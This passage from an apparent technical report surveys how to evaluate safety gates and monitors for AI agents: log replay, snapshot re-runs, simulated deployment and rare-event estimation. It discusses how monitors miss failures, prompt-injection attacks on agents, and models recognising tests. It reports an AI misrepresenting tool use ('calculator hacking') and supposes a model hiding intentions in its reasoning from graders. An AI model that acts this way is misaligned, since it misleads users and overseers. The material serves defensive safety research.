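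With q = 10% and p = 50%, both systems produce the same log when there is no gate, with harm in 10% of episodes (complete runs of an agent on a task), always at the first step. If a gate blocks the first action and allows the second, harm falls to zero in system A and rises to 50% of episodes in system B. To prevent all harm, the gate must block one action per episode in A and two in B. On average, 0.9 of the blocked actions are harmless in A and 1.4 in B. The operator cannot determine which system is running from the ungated logs and the monitor's scores.

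In another of Ray's models, a static estimate gives only a third of the real rate of harm. The monitor gives 40% of first proposals a high score, and 80% of those are harmful. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are harmful. Without a gate, harm occurs in 44% of episodes. An operator who blocks the high-scoring proposals and assumes the agent won't try again expects harm in 12%. But the agent does try again, with a proposal that gets a low score and is harmful 60% of the time, so harm occurs in 36% of episodes. A gate that keeps a record of the first block and also blocks the second attempt reduces harm to 12%, but it blocks three times as many harmless proposals as the first gate. The monitor's input should therefore include any earlier blocks in the episode.

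Ray also ran real agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The same 389 episodes ran with and without each of two gates:

| Gate's monitor | Attack succeeded only without the gate | Attack succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | 34 | 5 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 29 | 22 |

Ray reads the last column as attacks that the gate created by diverting the agent, but some of them may be ordinary variation. Two ungated runs of these episodes had 45 and 38 successful attacks, so at least seven results changed without a gate. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would show how much of the last column is noise.

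### Replaying a log up to the first difference

Zhao and colleagues work out how much of a proposed gate's effect an operator can read from an existing log. Their framework, AGENT-RISK, goes through each logged episode and applies the new gate's rule to the recorded scores until the new gate would do something the old one did not. Up to that point, the log shows exactly what would have happened. After it, there are three cases:

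- The episodes agree if the new gate would never have acted differently. The logged outcome stands.
- The new gate stops the episode. The log shows what happened before the stop, and the operator declares in advance how to count what comes after.
- The new gate refuses a call and the episode continues. The agent then responds to a refusal that the log doesn't contain.

The chance of harm under the new gate is the sum of the three:

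P(harm) = P(agree and harm) + P(stop and harm) + P(continue and harm)

The toy episode from the start, whose four calls score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, can fall into any of the cases. The logging gate ran all four.

| Proposed gate | First difference | Case | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops above 0.98 | None | Agree | Nothing |
| Stops above 0.94 | Third call | Stop | Whether any harm came before the third call |
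| Refuses above 0.94, allows retries | Third call | Continue | Everything after the refusal |

This works only if nothing else about the system changes and the agent doesn't know about the new gate before it acts. The value assigned to a stop is also an assumption. In one log of 1,000 episodes, replay with a stopping gate predicted harm in 3.9%, assuming no harm after a stop. The gate would have stopped 372 episodes before any harm. If a fraction p of those still led to harm, perhaps because the agent left a job half finished, the true rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × p, which would pass 10% once p reached about 16%.

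When Zhao and colleagues ran that gate live, harm occurred in 3.0% of episodes. This was within the margin of three percentage points they had set beforehand, but that margin is about as large as the rate itself.

### What the log has to keep

The second row of the table shows why the timing of harm matters. A gate that stops the episode at the third call prevents harm from the fourth call but is too late to prevent harm from the second. A log that records only "harm occurred" has the same entry in both cases, and collecting more episodes of the same kind doesn't distinguish them.

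Zhao and colleagues prove that a log is enough to settle the agreeing and stopped cases if and only if any two episodes with the same record contribute the same amount to the answer. In their tests, the timing of harm was the only field whose loss changed the harm rate they could certify. With timing recorded, they could certify from 300 logged episodes, at 95% confidence, that a stopping gate would hold harm to at most 6.4%. When timing was missing, they had to assume that every harm came before the stop, which raised the bound to 15.9%.

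An operator can leave a field out of the log if other fields determine it. The researchers recomputed all 3,589 monitor scores in one log. In a simulated airline booking system, they also recovered the timing of harm in all 1,200 episodes, because the bookings depend only on the logged calls. Anyone with the scores and the rule can also work out the old gate's decisions. If a gate releases actions at random, its decisions can be recovered this way only if the log keeps the random draw.

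### Harm per step and harm per episode

When a log records whether each step was harmful, another possible mistake is to judge the gate by the share of steps that are harmful. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with the share of episodes that include harm. It replayed 984 AgentDojo episodes from each of two language models and set a stopping gate's threshold to keep one measure or the other under a limit.

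Limiting the share of steps that were harmful kept that share low but often didn't reduce the share of episodes with harm. At three of the four settings shown, harm occurred in 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5% of episodes, the same rates as with no gate. One harmful step in a 20-step episode is 5% of its steps, so if 13.3% of such episodes include one, the average harmful share is 0.67%. Adding harmless steps lowers it further. This dilution follows from the definition of the measure, but the comparison doesn't isolate the measure's effect, because the gate with the limit on steps also saw less context than most of the others.

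In the running example, 110 of the million actions are harmful, or 0.011%. If the million actions came from 50,000 episodes of 20 actions each, with at most one harmful action per episode, 0.22% of episodes would include harm. The per-episode rate is the relevant one for a catastrophe.

Some harms result only from several actions combined. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. A labeller judging each action alone could mark all three harmless. Their method checks everything the agent has executed so far and keeps any harm on record, even if the agent later repairs it.

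Replay provably gives the same result as a live stopping gate if the gate does nothing the agent can notice before stopping it. A gate that issues warnings or permits retries doesn't meet this condition, so the operator needs new runs.

### Re-running only the open cases

Zhao and colleagues tested how few new runs are enough. Their agent used shell commands to do coding tasks in a sandbox, and they defined harm as executing a command that broke one of four rules, such as the ban on network access. With no gate, these harms occurred in 34% of episodes, and most were far from catastrophic.

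The researchers logged 7,200 episodes under a gate that let every command run, and saved 16,456 snapshots, one before each step with a raised score. They then considered two stricter gates, each of which refused calls that scored above its threshold and allowed two retries. Gate 1 would have refused a call in 1,032 of the logged episodes, and gate 2, which had a lower threshold, in 2,929. In each case, they restored the snapshot from just before the first refusal, refused the call and let the agent continue under that gate. They fixed their predictions before looking at 14,400 live episodes with the same gates.

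| Estimated share of episodes with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Log plus re-runs | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Live gate | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Shortcut: count each refusal as a stop | 0.245 | 0.100 |
| Shortcut: delete refused calls, keep the rest | 0.311 | 0.190 |
| Shortcut: ignore the gate | 0.345 | 0.345 |

The ranges in the first row are worst-case bounds. For gate 2, the log settles 4,271 agreeing episodes, 387 of them harmful, and 92 in which the refusal came at the last step, 23 of them harmful. The other 2,837 are open. If the agent always gave up after a refusal, the rate would be 0.100, and if every open episode ended in harm, it would be 0.451. The re-runs found harm in 730 of the open episodes:

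(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 = 0.158

About 310 of those 730 had already done harm before the refusal. Roughly 420 did their first harm afterwards, and an operator who treats a refusal as the end of the episode misses them. Deleting the refused calls and keeping the rest of the log makes the opposite mistake, because it assumes the refusals had no effect on what the agent did next.

The differences were large enough to change a decision. The researchers had agreed to approve a gate only if, at 95% confidence, it held harm to 25% or less and task success to at least 37%. The log alone wasn't enough to approve or reject either gate. With the re-runs, gate 2 passed and gate 1 failed, and the results were the same in the live runs. An operator who counted refusals as stops and took the estimates at face value would have approved gate 1. Once the log existed, the re-runs needed 15% as many agent calls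 as testing both gates live.

Re-running blocked actions can also take less storage. If a gate's threshold is fixed, the first call it blocks must score higher than every earlier call. In the toy episode, the fourth call can't be the first one blocked, because any threshold low enough to block its score of 0.30 would already have blocked the earlier call that scored 0.97. If the snapshots are used only to measure harm, this reduces the number needed from 16,456 to 6,332.

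### Judging a looser gate from a stricter gate's log

These results support an inference from a permissive gate to a stricter one. An operator whose gate is already blocking dangerous actions needs the opposite inference, which is harder:

| | The gate ran everything | The gate was already blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to be judged | Stricter | Looser |
| Missing from the log | The agent's response to a refusal | The blocked action's effects and what the agent would do next |
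| A re-run begins with | A refusal | The blocked action |
| Tested by Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No |

They give a small example of why the second column is hard. A gate blocks every proposal, and the operator wants to know what would happen if it allowed them all. The harm depends on a fact about the environment that nobody logged, such as whether a file path leads to a test copy or to the production database. The looser gate would cause harm in 10% of cases if the path leads to production 10% of the time, and in 90% if it leads there 90% of the time, but the log would be the same in both situations.

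Recording the right fact would solve the problem, but the operator would have to know in advance which fact matters. A snapshot preserves it whether or not anyone thought to log it, provided that the fact is inside the saved environment. To recover the censored outcome, an operator could do the following:

1. When the gate blocks an action, save the files, memory and running processes, along with the agent's context and its remaining steps.
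2. Restore the snapshot several times in isolation, with no route to real customers or money.
3. In half of the copies, let the action run. In the other half, refuse it in the same words as the real gate.
4. Let the agent continue in every copy, and check the whole episode for harm by a rule fixed in advance.

The two halves estimate both potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), as probabilities. Suppose 12 of 20 copies end in harm when the action runs, and 5 of 20 still do when the gate blocks it, because the agent finds another route. The action is dangerous, but blocking it lowers the risk by only 35 percentage points, from 60% to 25%. An operator who ran only the first half would credit the gate with removing the full 60 points.

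In the running example, re-running all 1,000 blocked actions would find the 100 harmful ones and add 100 new harmful examples to the monitor's training data. If re-running them all is impractical, re-running a random 200 would give an estimate of 100 harmful actions in total, give or take about 19, compared with about 41 for the 5% random release. The re-runs cause no real harm as long as the isolation holds. These figures assume the copies behave exactly like the original.

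### How faithful the copy has to be

A saved copy of the workspace reproduces an agent's live behavior much better than a fresh test environment does. Zhao and colleagues had one agent start a task and a second agent continue in the same workspace. The second agent broke a rule in 11.5% of live runs, about 11.8% of runs from a snapshot of the first agent's workspace, and 17.8% of runs on the same tasks in a clean workspace.

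Partial copies can fail in less obvious ways. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that an environment's state includes both its files and the memory of its running programs. Some coding agents undo their work by resetting files with Git, a version-control tool, which leaves running programs with data in memory about files that no longer exist. In the test of the two retry gates, all 3,961 restored copies passed their checks, but the checks on the restored environment compared only files. In an earlier experiment, none of ten attempts to restore an episode partway through passed.

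The error from bad copies is at most the share of episodes that need a re-run multiplied by the largest error in any re-run's chance of harm. Even if the gate blocks only one action in 1,000, this error can be large relative to the number of harmful actions. In the running example, re-runs that are wrong by five percentage points could put the estimate off by 50 harmful actions, half of the true number.

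More re-runs don't remove this error. Suppose an operator would allow the 500 borderline actions from the earlier example if fewer than 5% of such actions are harmful, and the true figure is 2%. The operator wants a 95% chance of approving them, and at most a 5% chance of approving a group that is over the limit. Zhao and colleagues prove that the average number of re-runs must be at least

n = kl(0.95, 0.05) / kl(0.02, 0.05 − γ)

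where γ is the largest possible error in a re-run's chance of harm, and kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how hard it is to tell two rates apart.

| Possible error in a re-run, γ | Re-runs needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 220 |
| 1 percentage point | 420 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,360 |
| 3 percentage points or more | No number is enough |

Comparing re-runs with live results helps but doesn't measure γ, since errors in different episodes can cancel out. In all four of the researchers' comparisons, the live harm rate was higher than the rate predicted from the re-runs, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. A gap that size hardly matters when the harm rate is 16%, but it could matter a great deal to an operator who is checking that a catastrophe is rare enough.

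Training a monitor is even more demanding, because each label has to be right, not just the total. The best evidence comes from a smaller experiment with 1,200 pairs of episodes. The prediction from the log and re-runs matched the live result in all but one pair, and both members of 35 pairs showed harm. The researchers had set up the models to return the same output for the same input, which a commercial service may not do. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents inevitably produced different tool calls after a restore. When outputs vary like this, a single re-run shows only one of many possible continuations, so its result is a noisy label.

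### When the agent is no longer the one in the log

Telling an agent about the gate can change how the agent behaves. On 400 tasks, a gate that the agent didn't know about stopped 153 episodes. When Zhao and colleagues announced the same gate in the agent's instructions, it stopped 181. Ten episodes included harm in each case, so the announcement had no visible effect on harm. The experiment can't show whether the extra stops came from what the announcement said or from adding any text to the instructions.

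If an operator already has a gate in place, the agent in the log has already had actions blocked and may have started to avoid or disguise certain commands. If the operator then loosens the gate, the agent may propose actions that never appeared in the log, so the operator will have no snapshots from which to re-run them. The experiments also used only honest agents, so they don't show whether a dishonest one would behave well in a copy it recognised as a test.

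After the model is replaced, replaying the log almost never reproduces the original episodes. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 episodes with the same inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced all of them and a newer, larger model reproduced none. Even the original model reproduced only two after a change in the low-level code that ran it. The operator can still start a new model from old snapshots to see how it would act in situations that its predecessor reached. But to learn how often the new model would reach those situations, or which new ones it would create, the operator has to run it from the beginning of each task.

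### What lies outside the snapshot

Many of the worst actions affect systems outside the agent's environment. Restoring a saved state can't recall an email or reverse a bank transfer, for example. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) surveys tools that save and restore agents, and finds that they still can't handle external state or lasting effects.

A blocked action has no effects to reverse, but re-running it from a snapshot that omits external systems can make it look harmless. Suppose the gate blocked a command to delete a remote production database. The snapshot holds the database's address and the agent's password, but not the database itself. In an isolated copy, the command can't connect, so it fails and the re-run ends without harm. An operator who took this as the outcome would label one of the most dangerous actions in the log as harmless. A re-run in which the blocked action failed to reach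 its target should therefore count as a missing outcome.

Sometimes the operator can rebuild the outside system. In the airline test, the researchers restored each case by repeating the logged changes to the booking database. The combined estimate was harm in 49.75% of episodes, compared with 49.83% in live runs. A company could do the same with its own databases if it logs every change, including those made by people and other programs. But repeating logged changes can't reproduce how a supplier would decide to answer a message, so actions like that need a stand-in for the supplier.

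## Simulating failures that deployment never shows

Engineers can simulate failures, including kinds that have never appeared in the logs. Some do this to give a monitor harmful examples to learn from, and others to estimate how often a model would misbehave after release. Failures can be far more common in a training set than in deployment, as long as they resemble real ones. But an estimate of frequency is wrong unless the simulated situations are as common as they are in deployment, or the analyst can correct for the difference.

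### Learning from simulated consequences

A simulator can show what follows any action, including those that a real gate would block. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, used this to train ReGuard, a guardrail that learns from what happens after an action instead of from labels on its text. Each simulated state has a margin, ℓ, which measures the distance to failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For a shopping agent, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. For a driving agent, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The value of a situation z is the smallest margin that the agent will ever reach if it does its best from there:

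V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. The guardrail scores a proposed action a by looking at the next state and everything after it:

Q(z, a) = min(ℓ in the next state, expected V from then on)

Suppose an account holds $1,500 and must never fall below $1,000. An agent proposes a $300 payment, which leaves a margin of $200. But an unavoidable $400 bill is due tomorrow and will reduce the balance to $800. The payment's score is therefore −$200, and the guardrail replaces it with a safer action. The payment would count as harmless if it were labeled only by the next state. Pandya and colleagues trained a second monitor on labels of that kind, and it could not reliably warn early enough for the agent to recover.

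ReGuard is a small language model with one billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning. In the driving simulator, it did much better than models that judged safety from the text alone:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the exact state of the world | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
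| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Most of the gap between the second and third rows comes from the labels. When the researchers repeated the third row's training with labels from the first row's guardrail, success rose to 81.9%. GPT-5 is now an old model, and it might have done better even then with more reasoning.

ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempt would fail, because it overestimated its ability to recover. This is a serious weakness for a gate. In the shopping test, it kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without this training, and eight carts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

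Pandya and colleagues trained and tested ReGuard in simulation, so their results can't show how many real failures it would catch. They also acknowledge that many kinds of agent have no simulator that measures harm reliably. A driving simulator can detect a collision, but in a simulated company someone has to decide how much harm a leaked contract would do.

### Failures that are too easy to spot

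People who invent failures tend to make the danger obvious, because they start with the danger and build the scene around it. Real failures more often look like ordinary work. For example, Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's evaluation but only about 6% of the synthetic data leaks, although the two sets contain different kinds of harm.

A monitor can also learn to recognise simulated actions instead of harmful ones. Suppose an operator adds 1,000 invented harmful actions to the 999,000 real actions that the gate allowed. If the invented actions all use the same made-up company or style of file name, the monitor can separate the two groups by that detail alone. It would score almost perfectly in training and could miss every real disaster.

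A model can easily find such marks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records came from real use or from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The reasons it gave were mostly about format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A monitor trained on invented harms and real harmless actions would have the same clues for telling the two apart.

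The simplest defence is to generate harmless actions in the same simulator. For each simulated deletion of a production database, the operator can add a deletion of a test copy with the same company, tools and file names, so that these details no longer predict the label. Testing the monitor on a second simulator, built by other people and not used for training, would reveal some of the remaining shortcuts. Only real failures can show whether the monitor works outside simulation, and the 10 harms that the gate missed in the running example could serve as a small, unrepresentative test set.

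Simulated people can mislead a monitor too. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, ReGuard advised a driver played by a language model, which followed advice only if it sounded urgent. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its instructions in capitals, and safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Human drivers may react quite differently to warnings written this way.

### Giving real conversations to a new model

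Instead of inventing situations, a developer can take them from real use. Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour before release:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of those to track.
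4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and have another model grade the responses. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

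OpenAI's usual test, which covers only disallowed content, consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. Across all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

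For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates about as well overall as simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds, made up of 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times and 3 of the other 9. Simulation is therefore most useful when behaviour changes a lot between models, but a developer can't be sure in advance when that will happen.

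The simulation could detect a misbehaviour and still be badly wrong about how common it was. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of from these releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit showed that the simulation would have revealed it before release.

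To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment rather than from a change in what users asked. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers mainly blame a software pipeline that differed from the one serving real users, and they have since fixed it.

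The rate forecast before release can match the rate measured afterwards even when both are far too low, because the same grader produces both numbers and may miss a subtle kind of deception each time. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so a model that hid its intentions there could lower both numbers.

Outside researchers can use public conversations instead of private logs. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

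### Simulated tools and recognised tests

Regenerating a response shows which action an agent would propose, but not its effects. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' replies to coding agents. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees.

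The simulated tools became much more convincing when the model simulating them had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their replies, and read-only access to network services. Another model saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these materials and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them; guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 continued its own past runs with simulated tools, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

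This is encouraging, but the judge and the tool simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4 and could share biases about what looks real. A believable reply can also be wrong about the harm. "Deleted 3 rows" and "deleted 3 million rows" are equally plausible replies from a database. When the new model repeats a call from the original run, the simulator can copy the real reply. But an action that the gate blocked has no reply to copy, so the simulator has to predict the outcome that is missing from the log. Restoring a real saved state is safer where one exists.

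Starting simulations from real conversations largely solves the problem of models recognising tests, at least in chat. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. In 62% to 76% of runs on traditional alignment tests, the model reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

### The rarest events

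OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In the running example, 110 in a million proposed actions are harmful, so a simulation of 200,000 actions would contain about 22 and could measure them. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If an agent attempts a catastrophe once in 100 million actions, an operator would need to simulate 300 million for a 95% chance of seeing an attempt.

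Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, introduced this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a model would give a particular next token the highest probability. They ran the models on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 inputs.

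One of their approaches splits the model's internal activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs provide 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other approach, importance sampling, usually did better. It draws from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so:

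Estimated probability = (1/N) Σ Φ(y) · p(y) / q(y)

The sum runs over N samples from the proposal. Φ(y) is 1 if sample y is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(y) is its probability in normal use, and q(y) is its probability under the proposal. The ratio p(y)/q(y) weights each sample, as with logged propensities, but here the analyst chooses q instead of reading it from a gate's log.

Suppose an agent can destroy a production database by two routes, with a total probability of 10 in a million. It may issue a delete command directly, or it may run a cleanup script that deletes the database as a side effect. For simplicity, the table treats each route as a single output:

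| Route | Normal probability | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 | 50% | 0.000004 |
| Cleanup script | 8 in a million | 40% | 0.00002 | 1 in a million | 8 |

In 100 samples from the good proposal, about 50 are failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.00002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 / 100, or 10 in a million, which matches the true value. The estimate's standard deviation is 10% of that value. Sampling the agent directly would take about 10 million runs to be as precise.

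The poor proposal also yields about 50 failures in 100 samples, but nearly all of them come from the direct command. The estimate is then 50 × 0.000004 / 100, or 2 in a million, which is five times too low. Only about one set of 100 samples in 10,000 would include the cleanup script, and its estimate would be about 8%, or 8,000 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but almost all of them are too low, which is the dangerous direction. If the proposal could never run the script, even the average would be too low.

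An analyst can't tell from an ordinary set of samples that the proposal has missed some failures. The set contains plenty of failures with equal weights, so the effective sample size among them looks perfect. A proposal that finds no failures at all is easier to notice. Wu and Hilton warn that their importance sampling will probably estimate zero when no input that triggers the behaviour can be found.

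### Making the model worse on purpose

An analyst can build a proposal by altering the model itself. Wu and Hilton varied the input and always took the model's top choice. More recent methods often keep one prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a failure.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to fail more often. They show why frequent failures aren't enough:

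Variance = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here μ is the true probability of failure and r is the share of the proposal's samples that fail. The last term, χ², measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the normal mix. Both proposals for the database have an r of about 50%. The good one has a χ² of zero, but the poor one has a χ² of about 320,000, which makes the standard deviation of its estimate 80 times the true value.

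The training increases a proxy for the failure, such as the probability that a copy of the model issues a delete command, and penalises the copy for moving away from the original model. The penalty grows when the weights become too uneven. Yang and colleagues argue that the proxy can be too broad but must not be too narrow. If it also rewards harmless deletions, the analyst wastes some samples. If it leaves out a route to deletion, such as a cleanup script, the penalty can't bring that route back.

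They tested the method on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. In most of these events, the "failure" was a particular token appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, the method used less than 1/800 of the computing that direct sampling needed, even including the training. For GPT-2 events down to one in a billion, 95% of estimates from 128 samples typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the truth. If the true probability were one in 100 million, that range would run from one in 1.5 billion to one in 7 million. These estimates are rough, but a direct test of any practical size would usually give an estimate of zero.

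Training a new copy for each event saves compute only if the event is rare enough. For a three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 59 times as much compute as direct sampling. It also saved less for more complicated events, with a maximum saving of 11-fold when three words had to appear in any order.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) change the model with less effort, using activation steering. They take the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it while the model writes. To keep the importance weights under control, they mix the steered model's choices with the original's, or steer only the first part of the response.

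The study tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Steering matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and reportedly estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Brute-force sampling is a weak check at that probability, because 10,000 samples would contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison also left out requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful answers.

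These methods may also help produce training data. A good proposal makes the model fail in the ways it would naturally fail, with weights that show how common each way is. Failures that an engineer invents have neither advantage. A monitor trained on the sampled failures would still need examples of harmless work from the same altered model, or it might learn to recognise the alteration instead of the failures.

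### Copying the runs that look dangerous

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use weighted ensembles, a technique from physics that leaves the model unchanged. They pause a set of partly written responses at several points, copy those that look likely to end badly and discard some of the others.

Suppose 100 partial responses each have a weight of 1%, and 2 of them look dangerous. The algorithm continues with 50 copies of the dangerous ones and 50 of the ordinary ones. The dangerous copies split their original 2%, so each has a weight of 0.04%. The ordinary ones split the remaining 98%, so each has a weight of 1.96%. If 10 dangerous copies and no ordinary ones end in failure, the estimated probability of failure is 10 × 0.04%, or 0.4%.

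The estimate is right on average however the algorithm sorts the responses, but good sorting makes it more precise. In a test with toxic stories, the best version sorted early text by the model's internal activations and later text by its toxicity score, and was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Sorting by the toxicity of the text so far was about two fifths as efficient as direct sampling, and random sorting was about a fifth as efficient.

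This test provides only limited evidence about how the methods compare. Liu and colleagues report average errors of 4.2% for one version of their method, 10.5% for a method that learns a proposal and 34.7% for Angell and colleagues' steering. But these errors are measured against a "true" value estimated from about a million direct samples, of which only about 13 were toxic enough to count, so that value is uncertain by about 28%. The standard deviation of individual estimates was also larger than the probability being estimated.

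A stronger result comes from changing the definition of failure. The researchers ran each method for one toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the two methods with proposals gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on the original, narrower failure. Four versions of the weighted ensemble had errors between 1% and 14%. An operator who is unsure what a catastrophe will look like has good reason to prefer samples that don't depend on a single definition.

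| Method | Saving over direct sampling | Rarity where tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Over 800-fold in computing | One in 10 million to one in 100 million | Can miss whole routes to failure |
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | About one in 10,000 | Needs examples of the failure |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | About 2 times fewer samples | About one in 80,000 | Small saving, and a loss if sorting is poor |

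The savings come from different models and events, so we can't use them to rank the methods. At least in the versions tested, all three methods need access to the model's internals. The tests also used single responses rather than long agent runs. Over a long run, the multiplying weights described earlier would be a problem for the first two methods. A weighted ensemble avoids that multiplication, but it would need a snapshot of the agent's environment each time it copied a run.

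### From one prompt to many

An estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19%.

They therefore also forecast the worst case among many new requests, using ideas from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose chance of a harmful answer is at most τ, then among n new requests

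P(at least one exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

If one request in 1,000 has more than a 1% chance of a harmful answer, 1,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one such request. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the requests at random, so nearly every original question had versions in both groups. Predicting the worst case for questions on new topics would be harder. No forecast of this kind covers an attacker who searches for the worst request.

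For operators who rent a model and can't look inside it, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) offer a method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that needs only prompts and responses. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst responses, and makes small changes to them to find worse ones. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and 20% of the final prompts cause the failure, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 20%, or 2 in 10,000. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, though in those tests it looked only for extremely long responses. The prompts come from a mathematical distribution rather than from users, and Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. An operator could use the figures to compare two models, but not to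 predict the number of failures next month.

### Choosing which way to be wrong

Because these estimates can be off by a factor of 10 or more, the choice of method depends partly on which error costs more. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate e of a true probability p with the loss

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so the researchers adjusted each method's results before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

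They also tested a new method that approaches the failure in stages within the model's activations. It often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method of combining activation parts could do better because it tends to overestimate. An overestimate leads to some unnecessary blocking, but an estimate of zero may lead an operator to run the agent without a gate.

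## Pooling incidents across systems

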